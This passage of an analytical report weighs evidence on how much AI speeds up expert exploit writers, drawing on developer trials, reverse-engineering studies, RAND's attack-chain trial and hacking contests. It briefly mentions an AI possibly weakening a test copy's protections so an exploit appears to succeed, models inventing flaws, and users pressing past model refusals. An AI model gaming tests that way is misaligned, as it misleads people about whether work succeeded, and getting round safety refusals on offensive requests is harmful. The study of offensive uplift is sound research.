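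Self-reports and trials can also cover different work. Someone who says AI makes them "three times as fast" is probably thinking of the work they do now, much of which they might not have done without AI, whereas METR's trial timed tasks that developers had already planned. Some people have already adjusted their answers for overestimation, as METR's staff may have done, so discounting those answers would correct them twice. Exploit writers' published accounts of their own speedups have all these problems, and nobody knows how much to correct them, or in which direction.

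A trial of expert hackers could, with little extra work, measure how far their forecast and self-reported speedups are from the measured ones. Before random assignment, researchers would ask each hacker to forecast how long every task would take with and without AI. At the end, they would ask how much AI had helped and compare both answers with the recorded times.

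## How exploit writing differs from maintaining software

Until someone runs such a trial, the nearest substitute is to check which of the conditions behind METR's 2025 slowdown also hold for professional exploit writers. The 16 maintainers in METR's trial knew their projects well, worked on large, old codebases and answered to strict reviewers. Exploit writers share some of these conditions and face difficulties that the maintainers didn't. In the table, "up" marks a difference that should make AI help exploit writers more than it helped the maintainers.

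| Feature | METR's maintainers | Exploit writers | Effect on uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with the code | Five years on the project | Often none at the start | Up |
| Size and age of the code | 1.1 million lines, ten years old | Often as large and as old | Little change |
| Source code | Always available | Often missing | Probably up on small programs, unclear on large ones |
| Unwritten context | The developer had it and the AI didn't | Usually both lack it | Up |
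| Review and style standards | High | Few for a private exploit | Up |
| Checking finished work | Mostly by reading code | Mostly by running the exploit | Up |
| Checking claimed flaws | Rarely necessary | Necessary for every claim | Down |
| Failure in live use | Usually reversible | May expose the flaw and the attacker | Down |
| Model refusals | Rare | More common | Down |

These judgements cover only the direction of each effect. One large effect could outweigh several small ones, so counting the entries in the last column wouldn't give an overall answer.

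### Starting without knowledge of the code

AI slowed METR's maintainers most on the tasks they knew best, but exploit writers often begin with almost no knowledge of the code. For *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues asked 16 reverse engineers to repeat a recent analysis of their choice on a shared screen while explaining their decisions. The original analyses had taken from several hours to weeks. Reverse engineers typically have no source code, internal documentation or contact with the developers, and some programs contain deliberate obstacles to analysis.

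The participants first built an overview of what the program did. They then scanned the parts that looked most promising and tested specific questions about them, often by running the program. The answers led to new questions, so they alternated between scanning and testing until they reached their goal.

METR's maintainers could mostly skip getting an overview of the code, so an AI that shortens this step would save exploit writers time that the maintainers never spent. The saving could be large. In an earlier experiment that Votipka and colleagues cite, people took an average of 39 minutes to answer common questions about snippets of fewer than 150 lines of code that a tool had reconstructed from compiled programs. At that pace, 10,000 lines would take more than 40 hours. Specialists avoid reading everything this closely by using the overview to decide what to leave out.

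Experience helped the reverse engineers at every stage. They knew where to look first and recognized common patterns without reading line by line. A specialist can apply this knowledge to new targets, whereas a maintainer's knowledge is mostly about one project. AI might therefore do much of the slow reading while the specialist still decides what is worth reading. The study predates today's models, so it can't show whether AI would also be good at deciding that.

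Some specialists do get to know a target well. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* (Nosco, Marrero and colleagues) describes researchers at Google's Project Zero who found 26 bugs in Apple's Safari browser over a year, using tools they had built for the purpose. People who work like that for long enough know their target much as METR's maintainers know their code, so AI helps them less.

### Large programs and missing source code

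Exploit writers who target browsers and operating systems face code at least as large as the projects in METR's trial, but its size may hinder them less. Developers in the trial complained that AI agents edited unrelated parts of a file. An exploit is a separate program, so it doesn't have to fit into the target's code or leave the rest of it working.

The AI still has to find the relevant part of the target. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of 4,000 real compiled programs would fit into a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Even with a window of a million tokens (word fragments), 1.9% to 39.1% of the programs were too big, depending on the group. Those figures are for decompiled code, a tool's reconstruction of something like the original source. A plain listing of the processor's instructions takes about twice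 as much space. An agent can read a large program in pieces, as people do, but then the result depends on which pieces it picks.

Old code could be an advantage for someone looking for flaws. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examined a decade of public vulnerability records. In 2026, reports of severe flaws that had been in widely used code for ten years or more rose to several times their earlier number. AI may have made old code easier to search, but more people searching could also explain the rise.

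Missing source code makes the work harder for both the specialist and the AI, so its effect on uplift depends on which it slows more. *SoK: AI-Augmented Binary Reversing* (2026) explains that compilation removes names, data types and much of the evidence of what the programmer intended. The survey covers 246 papers on using AI to analyse compiled programs, only 13 of which were mainly about finding unknown vulnerabilities.

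Doria and colleagues also tested nine models on two small security exercises that human analysts had already attempted, and scored each model's understanding of the program out of seven. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the freely downloadable Kimi K3 all came within a point of the best human analysts on both exercises. Richer versions of the code, such as the original source, helped the downloadable models considerably but made no detectable difference to the leading commercial ones. If missing source code hinders people a lot but the strongest models only a little, uplift should be larger on programs whose source is unavailable.

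But that evidence has limits. Models that already score near the top of a seven-point scale have little room to improve, so the test could have missed a real disadvantage. Neither the people nor the models could run the program, which specialists normally do. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering*, reviewed 48 published studies and concluded that models regularly make things up when they analyse compiled code. A specialist who has to check every explanation saves less time. Many important targets are open source, though, and this difference doesn't apply to them.

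### Unwritten context and quality standards

The maintainers in METR's trial had unwritten knowledge of their projects, and they lost time when the AI lacked it. An exploit writer working on someone else's software usually lacks that kind of knowledge too. If the target is open source, its documentation, bug reports and user forums are public, and an AI can read them faster than a person can.

Specialists may still know more than the AI about how people run the software. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) tested several models on real code and found that they usually overstated how serious a flaw was, partly because they couldn't see all the other protections that would limit the damage. A specialist who knows about those protections has to correct the rating, or someone who believes it may waste days on the flaw.

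Exploit writers benefit from having fewer quality standards to meet than software maintainers. Becker and colleagues report that developers in METR's trial spent about the same time on changes after review whether or not they had used AI. They apparently did most of the extra cleaning up before they submitted their code. Nobody reviews the style of a private exploit or asks for a full set of tests, so the missing documentation and broken style rules that METR found in early agents' work would matter much less.

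A penetration tester or bug hunter has to write a report that explains the flaw and its effects. AI could probably speed up that writing, but the report is only a small part of the work.

### Checking a finished exploit and checking a claimed flaw

Most developers in METR's trial reported reading AI-written code line by line, whereas an exploit writer can run an exploit against a private copy of the target and see whether it works. Repeating the test takes machine time but little human attention. If the exploit works 59 times in a row, the writer can be 95% confident that it works at least 95% of the time under those conditions. The test doesn't cover other versions or settings, and the writer should check that the AI hasn't weakened the copy's protections to get a success. Even so, testing is usually much quicker than reading and judging someone else's code.

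A claimed flaw is harder to check. Lbath and colleagues treat finding a flaw and validating it as separate tasks, where validating means confirming real candidates with an input or procedure that demonstrates the flaw, and rejecting false ones. Automated tools have long produced more candidates than experts could easily sort through. A working demonstration confirms a real flaw at once, but a false claim is harder to reject, because a failed attempt to demonstrate the flaw may only mean that the specialist hasn't found the right input.

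Nosco and colleagues describe a similar range. Confirming a bug can be as simple as rerunning the program with the input that crashed it, or can require a complicated copy of the whole system.

The share of false claims depends heavily on the model. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, it ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 34.5% for Minimax-M3 with the same supporting software. If checking a claim takes three hours, a specialist would spend about 3.2 hours per real flaw with the first model and 4.6 hours with the second. Real flaws aren't always useful to an exploit writer, so the time per usable flaw would be higher.

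Someone who reports flaws to a software maker without checking them leaves that work to the maker. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that AI lets people report flaws in open-source software at machine speed, while maintainers' capacity to check the reports doesn't keep up. Reviewing reports was already slow and expensive for companies that pay outsiders to find flaws, according to *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025). The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their reward scheme in January 2026 to stop low-quality AI reports, according to a news story cited in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026).

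A person who submits unchecked reports of software flaws may feel much faster, and may even be faster, but the sender and reviewer together may spend more time. An exploit writer can't leave the checking to someone else, because a flaw that doesn't exist never produces a working exploit.

### Failure in live use and model refusals

When a maintainer merges a faulty change, someone can usually undo it. An exploit that fails against a live target may crash the system, alert its defenders or show them the flaw. A zero-day is worth most while nobody else knows about it, and by one estimate that Lbath and colleagues cite, other people independently rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. A careless failure could therefore expose a zero-day that would otherwise have stayed useful for years.

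In a January 2026 note on METR's measurements of AI ability, one of its researchers wrote that when reliability is critical and results are hard to verify, people should hand a task to AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. Using an exploit in a live operation fits that description well. Testing it on a private copy doesn't, because the result is easy to see and a failure does little harm. High stakes should reduce AI's speedup mainly by requiring more human testing before use. They hardly affect a researcher who only has to prove to a software maker that a flaw exists.

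Exploit writers constantly ask for things that a model's safety rules forbid, which maintainers rarely do. Companies also limit who can use their strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, to selected partners. Refusals affect specialists without special access more than others, since they may have to do a step by hand or use a weaker model, and either way they lose the time spent on the refused request.

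The disadvantage may not last long. Lbath and colleagues judge that models anyone can download became able to find and validate real flaws without human intervention within months of the first systems that could do so. A company can't refuse requests on a model that someone runs on their own computers. Criminals may therefore get much the same uplift as vetted defenders, but later. Neither of METR's trials could measure how much time a working specialist loses to refusals, since developers' ordinary tasks seldom trigger them.

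### Adding up the stages

AI affects the stages of a project differently, so the overall speed factor depends on how much time each stage takes:

speed factor = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + … + c)

Here w is a stage's share of the project's time without AI, and s is how many times faster AI makes that stage. If AI doesn't speed up a stage, its s is 1. The time added by checking the AI's output is c, also as a share of the project's time without AI.

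The share of time that hackers spend on each activity is largely unknown. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (2017) draws on professional hackers' reports of attacks they had carried out, but none of the reports gave these shares. For *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), Happe and Cito interviewed twelve security professionals about how they work and what they struggle with, but such interviews aren't designed to measure hours. Votipka and colleagues also described a process without timing its stages. The 40-hour project below and its speedups are therefore invented for illustration.

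| Stage | Without AI | AI doubles writing speed only | AI speeds up understanding, finding and writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the target | 16 hours | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| Finding a flaw | 10 hours | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| Writing the exploit | 10 hours | 5 hours | 2 hours |
| Testing it | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Checking the AI's output | none | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Total | 40 hours | 38 hours | 19 hours |
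| Speed factor | 1 | 1.05 | 2.1 |

For the case in which AI only helps with writing, the formula gives

1 / (0.4 + 0.25 + 0.25/2 + 0.1 + 0.075) = 1 / 0.95 ≈ 1.05

Doubling the writing speed saves five hours, but checking takes three. If the AI also refused to help with half of the writing, that stage would take 7.5 hours and the project 40.5, slightly longer than without AI. The developer trials mostly tested tools that write and edit code, so applying their results only to the writing stage would suggest very little uplift for the whole project. The speed factor of 2.1 requires large savings in understanding the target and finding the flaw.

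The result also depends on how long people spend checking the AI's output. According to METR's note, turning a measure of AI ability into a speedup would require recording the time people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and working by hand. In METR's 2025 trial, waiting and reviewing took about 15% of a task's original time. At that rate, they would take six hours in the invented project instead of three, the totals would become 41 and 22 hours, and the speed factors would become 0.98 and 1.8.

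The formula counts only hours of a person's work, so an agent that runs overnight adds only the time needed to start it and read the results. It also treats the stages as separate, although an AI summary of the target might make flaws easier to find, or much harder if the summary is wrong. Its most important omission is projects that never produce a working exploit.

### Attempts that fail

The developers in METR's trial finished nearly all of their tasks, but many attempts to write an exploit produce nothing. A specialist's output therefore depends on the success rate as well as the time per attempt.

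Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attempt takes 20 hours and one in ten succeeds, so a working exploit takes 200 hours on average. If AI makes each attempt 19% longer, the slowdown METR measured, but doubles the success rate to 20%, an attempt takes 23.8 hours and a working exploit takes 23.8 / 0.2 = 119 hours. The specialist produces exploits about 1.7 times as fast, even though each attempt takes longer. A rise in the success rate from 10% to 11.9% would be enough to cancel out the longer attempts.

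In the original example, the nine failures take up 180 of the 200 hours. If an AI did nothing but help the specialist recognize hopeless targets in 10 hours instead of 20, an exploit would take 110 hours (9 × 10 + 20). But wrongly ruling out good targets would lower the success rate, and the specialist would have trouble noticing because they wouldn't learn about the flaws they missed.

These calculations treat attempts as independent, but a specialist may learn something about the target from a failed attempt that makes the next one easier.

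The number of vulnerabilities found per hour combines time and success. *Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning* (2021) used this measure to compare five ways of looking for flaws in OpenMRS, a medical records system, with twelve people performing each. Manual, exploratory testing did notably better than the other four. Researchers could use the same measure to compare work with and without AI, if they also accounted for how serious the flaws were.

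But measuring success rates takes many hours of work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, a simple trial needs about 200 attempts with AI and 200 without. At the lengths assumed above, that is about 8,700 hours, or more than four years of one specialist's working time. METR's first trial produced a usable result from about 500 hours of work.

Estimates of how long a task takes depend on how researchers treat failed attempts. In METR's work on how long a task AI can complete, people did the same tasks, and METR left their failed attempts out of its time estimates because many of them failed for irrelevant reasons. A METR researcher notes that the estimates would have been higher if METR had counted a failure after some number of hours as evidence that the task takes longer than that. Failure is common in exploit writing, so this choice could change the estimates a great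 deal.

### Where developer results should transfer best and worst

Developer results should transfer best to a specialist who has studied the same target for years, has its source code, and uses an assistant that answers questions and suggests code. Like the maintainers in METR's two trials, this person already knows their way around the code and has to judge each suggestion. Those trials are the closest evidence for this case, and they would suggest a slowdown with the tools of early 2025 and a modest speedup, probably an underestimate, with those of late 2025. AI should help somewhat more with exploits because quality standards are looser and a finished exploit is easy to test, but refusals should reduce the benefit.

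| Kind of work | Closest developer evidence | Expected transfer |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar target, with an assistant | METR's two trials | Good |
| Reproducing a documented flaw in an unfamiliar product | Copilot and Google exercises | Fair |
| Looking for an unknown flaw in one unfamiliar target | METR's trials, for the time per attempt only | Poor |
| Searching many unfamiliar targets with agents | None | Worst |

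METR's results should apply least well to a search across many unfamiliar targets, especially if agents do much of the work. Its trials fixed the developers' tasks in advance, whereas a hacker who doesn't need to break into any particular system can go wherever the search is easiest. An experiment by Nosco and colleagues shows how much that freedom can matter. In November 2019 they divided twelve members of US Cyber Command into two teams of six. Each team spent four days on two programs chosen for it and four days on targets it picked from about 1,000, and the teams did these in opposite orders.

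The teams relied on fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. In repeated runs of their setups, the tools found between two and four distinct bugs when a team had worked on the two chosen programs, and between 23 and 49 when it had picked from the thousand. This roughly tenfold difference came from the choice of targets and is far larger than any measured speedup for developers. Nosco and colleagues accept that a thousand programs contain more bugs than two, and see that as a reason to search broadly. The experiment didn't involve language models, the bugs were distinct crashes, not confirmed vulnerabilities, and most applicants had less than two years' hacking experience.

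If AI cuts the hours needed to start on each new target, an expert could search many targets with much less help. A trial with fixed tasks would then understate uplift, perhaps by a lot. It could also overstate uplift if the agents made so many false claims that the expert spent their time rejecting them. The developer trials don't show which is more likely, because their participants rarely had to decide whether there was anything to find.

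It would count strongly against the first prediction if a study found that AI made specialists several times faster on targets they had known for years, with only an assistant. It would count against the second if experts who used agents to search many unfamiliar targets gained no more than METR's developers did.

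## Controlled studies of people doing hacking tasks

Searches of research papers and the web up to late 2026 found no randomized trial that gave AI to some professional exploit writers and not to others, though a company or an intelligence agency may have run one privately. The closest published studies of professionals cover related jobs. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) had 167 security analysts check a queue of 25 emails, some with an AI agent's verdicts and some without, but this is defensive work that involves no exploits. For *BinXSight* (2026), 15 professional reverse engineers and 12 doctoral students rated AI-written summaries of compiled programs, but ratings don't measure whether the summaries made anyone faster.

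A few other studies did have people take programs apart or break into test systems with AI's help. Two of them assigned AI access at random, but neither focused on people who write exploits for a living.

### Reverse engineering with an AI assistant

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria et al., 2026) tested what AI adds to reverse engineering. The participants were 24 self-described experts, who averaged six years' experience, and 24 self-described novices, who averaged two. They came from universities and security companies, and the researchers looked for people who had already used language models for this kind of work.

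Each participant received two small programs of about 450 lines each, without the source code. One handled requests from other computers and the other stored encrypted files. Participants had to explain in writing how someone could read a protected file. They could examine the code with a standard reverse-engineering tool but could not run the programs. The researchers turned off the AI features for one of the two programs, chosen at random.

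With the features on, participants could right-click a piece of code and have a model summarize it, rename its parts, identify a known algorithm or look for flaws. They could also use a chat window. GPT-4o was the default model, and the alternatives, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were from about the same time.

Two researchers scored every explanation from 0 to 8 and agreed on 98% of the individual points. They then calculated an understanding rate:

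understanding rate = score / minutes spent

Novices averaged 0.04 points a minute without AI and 0.07 with it, a rise that Basque and colleagues put at 98.55% using unrounded figures (p = 0.03). Experts were only slightly better with AI, and the difference was not statistically significant. With AI, novices understood the programs at a rate the researchers couldn't distinguish from the experts'.

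The paper also gives the novices' unaided rate as 0.06, which would cut the rise from 98% to about 17%. That figure is probably the average over all sessions, with and without AI, mislabelled as the unaided rate. The paper gives it alongside average scores of 4.79 for experts and 3.12 for novices, which are also labelled as unaided but match the averages over all sessions. The midpoint of the novices' rates without and with AI, 0.04 and 0.07, is also about 0.06. So the 98% rise is probably correct.

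### How much the experts' result rules out

The test was too small to show that experts gain nothing. A near doubling of the rate among 24 novices gave p = 0.03, not far below the usual limit of 0.05. If experts' rates vary about as much, the test would very probably have missed a gain of 20% or 30%. Basque and colleagues also compared the sessions with and without AI as if different people had done them. Comparing each expert's own work with and without AI, as METR did with its developers, is usually a more sensitive test.

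For the same reason, a statistically significant gain for novices and an insignificant one for experts don't prove that the two gains differ. Proving that requires testing the difference directly, which takes even more participants.

The scoring may have favoured novices with AI. Three of the seven checkpoints for one program and two of the seven for the other gave points for naming a well-known algorithm in the code. For functions (named blocks of code) that implemented known algorithms, AI suggested the right name 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. A novice could therefore gain points by asking the AI, while an expert would often have recognized the algorithm without it.

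Measuring points per minute also favors people who stop early. Someone who scores 5 points in an hour has a rate of 0.083, while someone who scores two easy points in 20 minutes and gives up has a rate of 0.1. An exploit writer has to complete every step, so a higher rate may not mean a faster exploit.

AI changed how the experts spent their time but hardly changed their overall rate. Experts with AI were up to 2.4 times as fast as those without it on four functions that implemented common algorithms, but took at least three times as long on two functions with custom code. Some of that extra time may have been time they saved elsewhere and chose to spend on the harder parts.

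With AI, the experts also produced more without understanding much more. They added 84 names, comments and other labels to the code, compared with 54 without AI. Labels that people wrote themselves were associated with higher scores, but AI-written labels were not. Counting labels, like counting pull requests, would have suggested a large gain. In a survey afterwards, many experts rated the AI features as more useful than the results supported, much as METR's developers had.

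### Flaws that weren't there

Three participants, all using AI, described a vulnerability that did not exist. The model had suggested it when they asked it to look for flaws, and they spent at least twice as long as average on the relevant functions. Participants who used the flaw-finding feature more tended to score lower overall (correlation −0.35, p = 0.01).

The correlation doesn't prove that the feature caused the low scores, because participants decided when to use it, and someone who was already stuck may have been more likely to try it. They used it in only 34 of their 1,517 requests to the AI. The false flaws are more direct evidence of harm, but there were only three.

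### The comparison with METR's developers

The researchers compared their results with METR's 2025 trial in a blog post on the site of EURECOM, the French research institute where one of them works. They point out that their experts didn't become uniformly slower, as METR's developers had on average. But they think that in both studies, checking the AI's answers and recovering from its mistakes used up the time that AI saved experts elsewhere.

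METR's interval of 2% to 39% more time with AI is compatible with the finding of no detectable change among 24 reverse engineers. Both results could come from tools whose benefits and drawbacks roughly cancel out for skilled people.

In the paper, 20 of 96 explanations (about 20%) contained a misunderstanding, and half of those came from sessions without AI. Only the three cases above involved a flaw that a model had invented. The post, however, says AI suggestions caused false leads, such as imaginary flaws, in about 20% of sessions, so the evidence that the work of checking AI suggestions cancelled the experts' gains is weaker than it suggests.

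Both studies also tested old tools. Basque and colleagues collected their data in 2024 and 2025, with models that could see only one function at a time unless the user pasted in more. Doria and colleagues tested 2026 models on the same two programs. An assistant as good as the best of those models might save an expert a lot of time, but nobody has repeated the human study with one.

### RAND's trial of attack exercises

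The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to run the largest randomized trial of how much AI helps people hack. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026, half with AI and half without. Those with AI used models including GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as chatbots.

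The participants worked through three attack chains, each a series of steps from a first foothold to control of a target. The institute wanted to know what AI does for people less skilled than expert offensive researchers, so RAND recruited novices and people with a technical background, some of whom had worked or studied in cybersecurity. The trial therefore provides no direct evidence about experts.

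AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed the exercises. On the easiest chain, the share who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants, but these differences were generally not distinguishable from chance. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so those exercises could not show a difference.

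An 18-point gain is large, and a bigger trial might well have confirmed it. If 80 of the participants were novices, half of them with AI, and about 30% finished, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 20 points. Reliably detecting a real 5-point gain would take about 1,300 people in each group. The lack of significance is therefore weak evidence about technical participants, except that it shows AI did not drastically change their chances of finishing.

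Novices gained the most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning AI gave people the basic skills or motivation to get started but didn't speed up every later step equally. Experts don't need onboarding, so this part of the gain shouldn't carry over to them.

Refusals hindered some participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that half needed at least three follow-ups.

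### What happens when researchers time only the finishers

Among novices who completed a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those without. For technical participants, the factor was 1.4. These are the trial's closest equivalents to a developer speed factor, but neither is statistically significant, and both have a problem that more participants wouldn't solve.

The finishers in the two groups may differ in skill despite random assignment, as in the Copilot experiment by Peng and colleagues, and the problem is worse here because so many people failed. If AI helps weaker participants finish, the finishers with AI include people who would have run out of time without it.

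In an invented example, each group has ten people and a limit of eight hours. AI halves the time of the two strongest people and lets two weaker ones finish.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who finish | 2 | 4 |
| Their times, in hours | 3, 5 | 1.5, 2.5, 5, 7 |
| Average time of finishers | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Hours worked by all ten people | 72 | 64 |
| Hours worked per finished exercise | 36 | 16 |

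The average among people who finished suggests that AI gave no speedup, although nobody was slower with it and the strongest people were twice as fast. Counting everyone's hours gives a factor of 2.25, which combines the speedup with the higher success rate.

The error can also go the other way and make the speedup from AI look larger than it is. If people with AI give up when it doesn't solve the task, while people without it keep going and eventually finish, the slowest times are missing only from the AI group.

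In RAND's trial, AI seems to have increased the number of finishers more among novices than among technical participants. If those extra finishers were slower than the rest, the estimate of 2.2 for novices is too low by more than the estimate of 1.4 for technical participants, and the true gap between the two groups is wider. But this correction matters less than the wide range of plausible values around both estimates.

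### A competition in which teams chose AI

Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, ran a three-day capture-the-flag contest called NeuroGrid in November 2025, with 36 challenges at four difficulty levels. Some teams used AI agents supervised by people. The company's report, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, compares 120 AI teams with 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one challenge. About 73% of the AI teams and 46% of the human-only teams solved at least one.

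| Teams compared | Solve rate, AI teams relative to human-only teams | Speed factor, AI teams relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | not given |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

Toward the top of the ranking, AI teams had a smaller advantage in solving challenges and a larger advantage in speed. The company concludes that AI makes elite teams much faster but not much more capable. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

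Hack The Box calls this a controlled comparison, but teams chose whether to enter with AI. Teams that brought a working agent to a contest may have been more motivated or better prepared than the others. The company could also benefit from the finding that security teams need training in AI.

Hack The Box calculated the solve-rate ratios in an unusual way. It divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate for each challenge, then averaged the ratios. If AI teams solve an easy challenge 40% of the time and human teams 20%, while on a hard one the rates are 10% and 2%, the ratios are 2 and 5. Their average is 3.5, although AI teams solve only 2.3 times as many challenges per attempt overall. A few hard challenges that hardly any human team solved can therefore raise the average a lot.

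The speed figures use the median time of teams that solved each challenge, so they also leave out teams that failed. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were marginally slower on average across all solving teams, while the company's own figure has them 43% faster. According to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), lower-ranked AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops. A few very slow teams might explain the conflict, since they can raise the average without changing the median much, but the 1.4x speedup remains in doubt.

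### A student contest in which everyone had AI

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 of the 95 people at a 24-hour contest on a university campus. Most of the 41 were undergraduates, and only three counted as experts. All of them could use the same AI assistant, which ran Claude models, so the study has no comparison group without AI and can't measure how much AI helped. It is useful for seeing how people worked with the assistant.

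Before the contest, most participants expected to work by trial and error and to review the AI's suggestions. In the logs, they mostly pasted in a whole challenge and asked the AI to solve it. When it suggested a command, the median participant reported the result after 23 seconds, and people rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. By contrast, most developers in METR's 2025 trial reported reading AI code line by line. In a contest, a wrong command does little harm and people see the result at once. The same is true when an exploit writer tests on a private copy of a target.

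On hard challenges, this way of working tended to lead people with little security knowledge to follow a wrong idea for a long time, because they couldn't tell it was wrong. Stronger participants gave the AI their hypotheses and selected observations, which steered it toward better approaches.

People with more AI experience also did better, succeeding in 62% of attempts, against 27% for those with little. But Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by how many security challenges people had solved with AI, so that measure partly reflects security experience. Basque and colleagues asked how often people used AI for reverse engineering and found no link between that and results. Some participants with little security knowledge but much AI experience scored well, and the highest scorers had both. People with little AI experience got 91% of the refusals, so professionals may lose less time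 to refusals than RAND's participants did.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one novice, who was also one of the two researchers, using an AI agent on contest challenges for about a year. One person's record isn't enough to estimate how much AI helps, but it fits RAND's finding that AI helps beginners get started.

### Do novices gain more than skilled hackers?

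At first sight, the two randomized studies support skill levelling and NeuroGrid contradicts it.

| Study | Tool | Less skilled | More skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque and colleagues | Assistant, GPT-4o by default | Understanding rate up 98% | No significant change |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Chatbots of 2025 | Completion up 18 points, 2.2 times as fast | Completion up 5 points, 1.4 times as fast |
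| Hack The Box | Supervised agents of late 2025 | All teams: 3.2 times the solve rate, 1.4 times as fast | Top 5%: 1.69 times the solve rate, 4.1 times as fast |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. In all three studies, stronger people gained less in how much they solved or understood. NeuroGrid differs only on speed. A team that can already solve nearly everything has little room to solve more, so AI can help it mainly by saving time. Aguirre and colleagues' technical participants were well short of that level, since they rarely finished the harder chains.

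The limit on success is less likely to apply to expert exploit writers, because many of their attempts fail. AI could raise both their success rate and their speed, but easy exercises would not show any gain in success rate.

The age of the models explains little of the gap between RAND and NeuroGrid, because the contest took place while RAND's trial was running. The kind of tool might explain more. RAND's participants typed questions into a chatbot, whereas NeuroGrid's AI teams had agents that carried out steps themselves. Someone with good judgement can direct an agent and spot when it has gone wrong, but a beginner may let it loop without making progress, as IT Brief describes. RAND researchers later gave the same attack chains to agents with newer models, and the agents solved each in under an hour (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of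 novices*). With tools that good, a novice's lack of judgement might matter less again.

A bigger problem is that Hack The Box defined elite teams by their results in the contest itself. Suppose all teams were equally skilled, and AI made some much faster and others slower, depending on how well their agent suited the challenges. The faster teams would rank at the top, and the data would show a huge speedup for "elite" teams even though skill had played no part. To test whether skilled people gain more from AI, researchers need to measure skill before the contest, or at least without AI, as Basque and colleagues tried to do.

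The elite AI group was also small, with only six teams if Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group separately. At least one of NeuroGrid's best AI performers was a company's security agent, which Tang and colleagues tested, and its developers had presumably tuned it for this kind of challenge. The 4.1 may therefore largely reflect how fast a few good agents were, and it is a poor estimate of how much access to AI speeds up a typical expert.

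The evidence that AI helps novice hackers more than experts is moderate for success on exercises and weak for speed. It comes from two randomized studies, one that found a significant gain only for novices and one that found no clear gain for anyone. The evidence that AI helps experts more comes from one contest, whose design alone could have produced that result. I would not use either pattern to adjust a speedup measured in software developers up or down for expert hackers.

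### The transfer predictions against these results

None of these studies tested an expert using an assistant on a familiar target, where developer results should carry over best, or an expert using agents to search many unfamiliar targets, where those results should carry over worst. Every target was new to the participants, and every exercise had a planted solution.

The studies give evidence on some of the reasons behind the predictions, such as the expectation that AI helps more on unfamiliar code. Basque and colleagues' experts gained little even though the code was unfamiliar to them. But the programs had only about 450 lines, and an experienced analyst can get an overview of that much code quickly. AI might save much more time on a browser with millions of lines, where getting an overview can take weeks.

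If AI saves experts no time on understanding a target, the hypothetical 40-hour project takes 27 hours with AI instead of 19, and its speed factor falls from 2.1 to about 1.5. The factor falls further if AI also doesn't speed up the search for a flaw. Participants in Basque and colleagues' study generally distrusted the feature meant to help with that search.

The three invented flaws are a small but direct example of time spent on false claims, which was another reason to expect less uplift. The students' habit of running suggestions without reading them supports a reason to expect more uplift, that testing is quicker than code review. The refusals in the RAND study confirm that hackers meet more refusals than developers do, but they don't show how many hours a professional loses to them.

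The speed factor of 1.4 for RAND's technical participants is close to the 1.27 for Google's engineers on unfamiliar code. That would fit the prediction that developer results carry over fairly well to reproducing known flaws. But the 1.4 could be due to chance, it covers only participants who finished, and they were not experts.

Basque and colleagues have shown that a better test is feasible. They ran their study through a web browser so that busy experts could join at any time, and sessions lasted a little over an hour per program. Someone could repeat it with current agents, let participants run the programs, and require a working exploit at the end. Including some programs with no usable flaw would also measure the time experts lose on such targets, which no trial has yet recorded with and without AI.

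## Evidence from autonomous agents and from exploit writers' accounts

In most of the trials so far, a person did the work and an AI helped. An agent can now take over a whole stage, such as searching a program for flaws, and run for hours while the expert does something else. The expert's time then goes to choosing targets, briefing the agent, keeping it within its instructions and checking its findings. The developer trials hardly timed this kind of work, so experts who direct agents differ from the developers in those trials in the work they do as well as in having newer models.

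Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a specialist working by hand needs 200 hours per working exploit. If the specialist hands targets to an agent instead, then

expert hours per exploit = (b + k) / q

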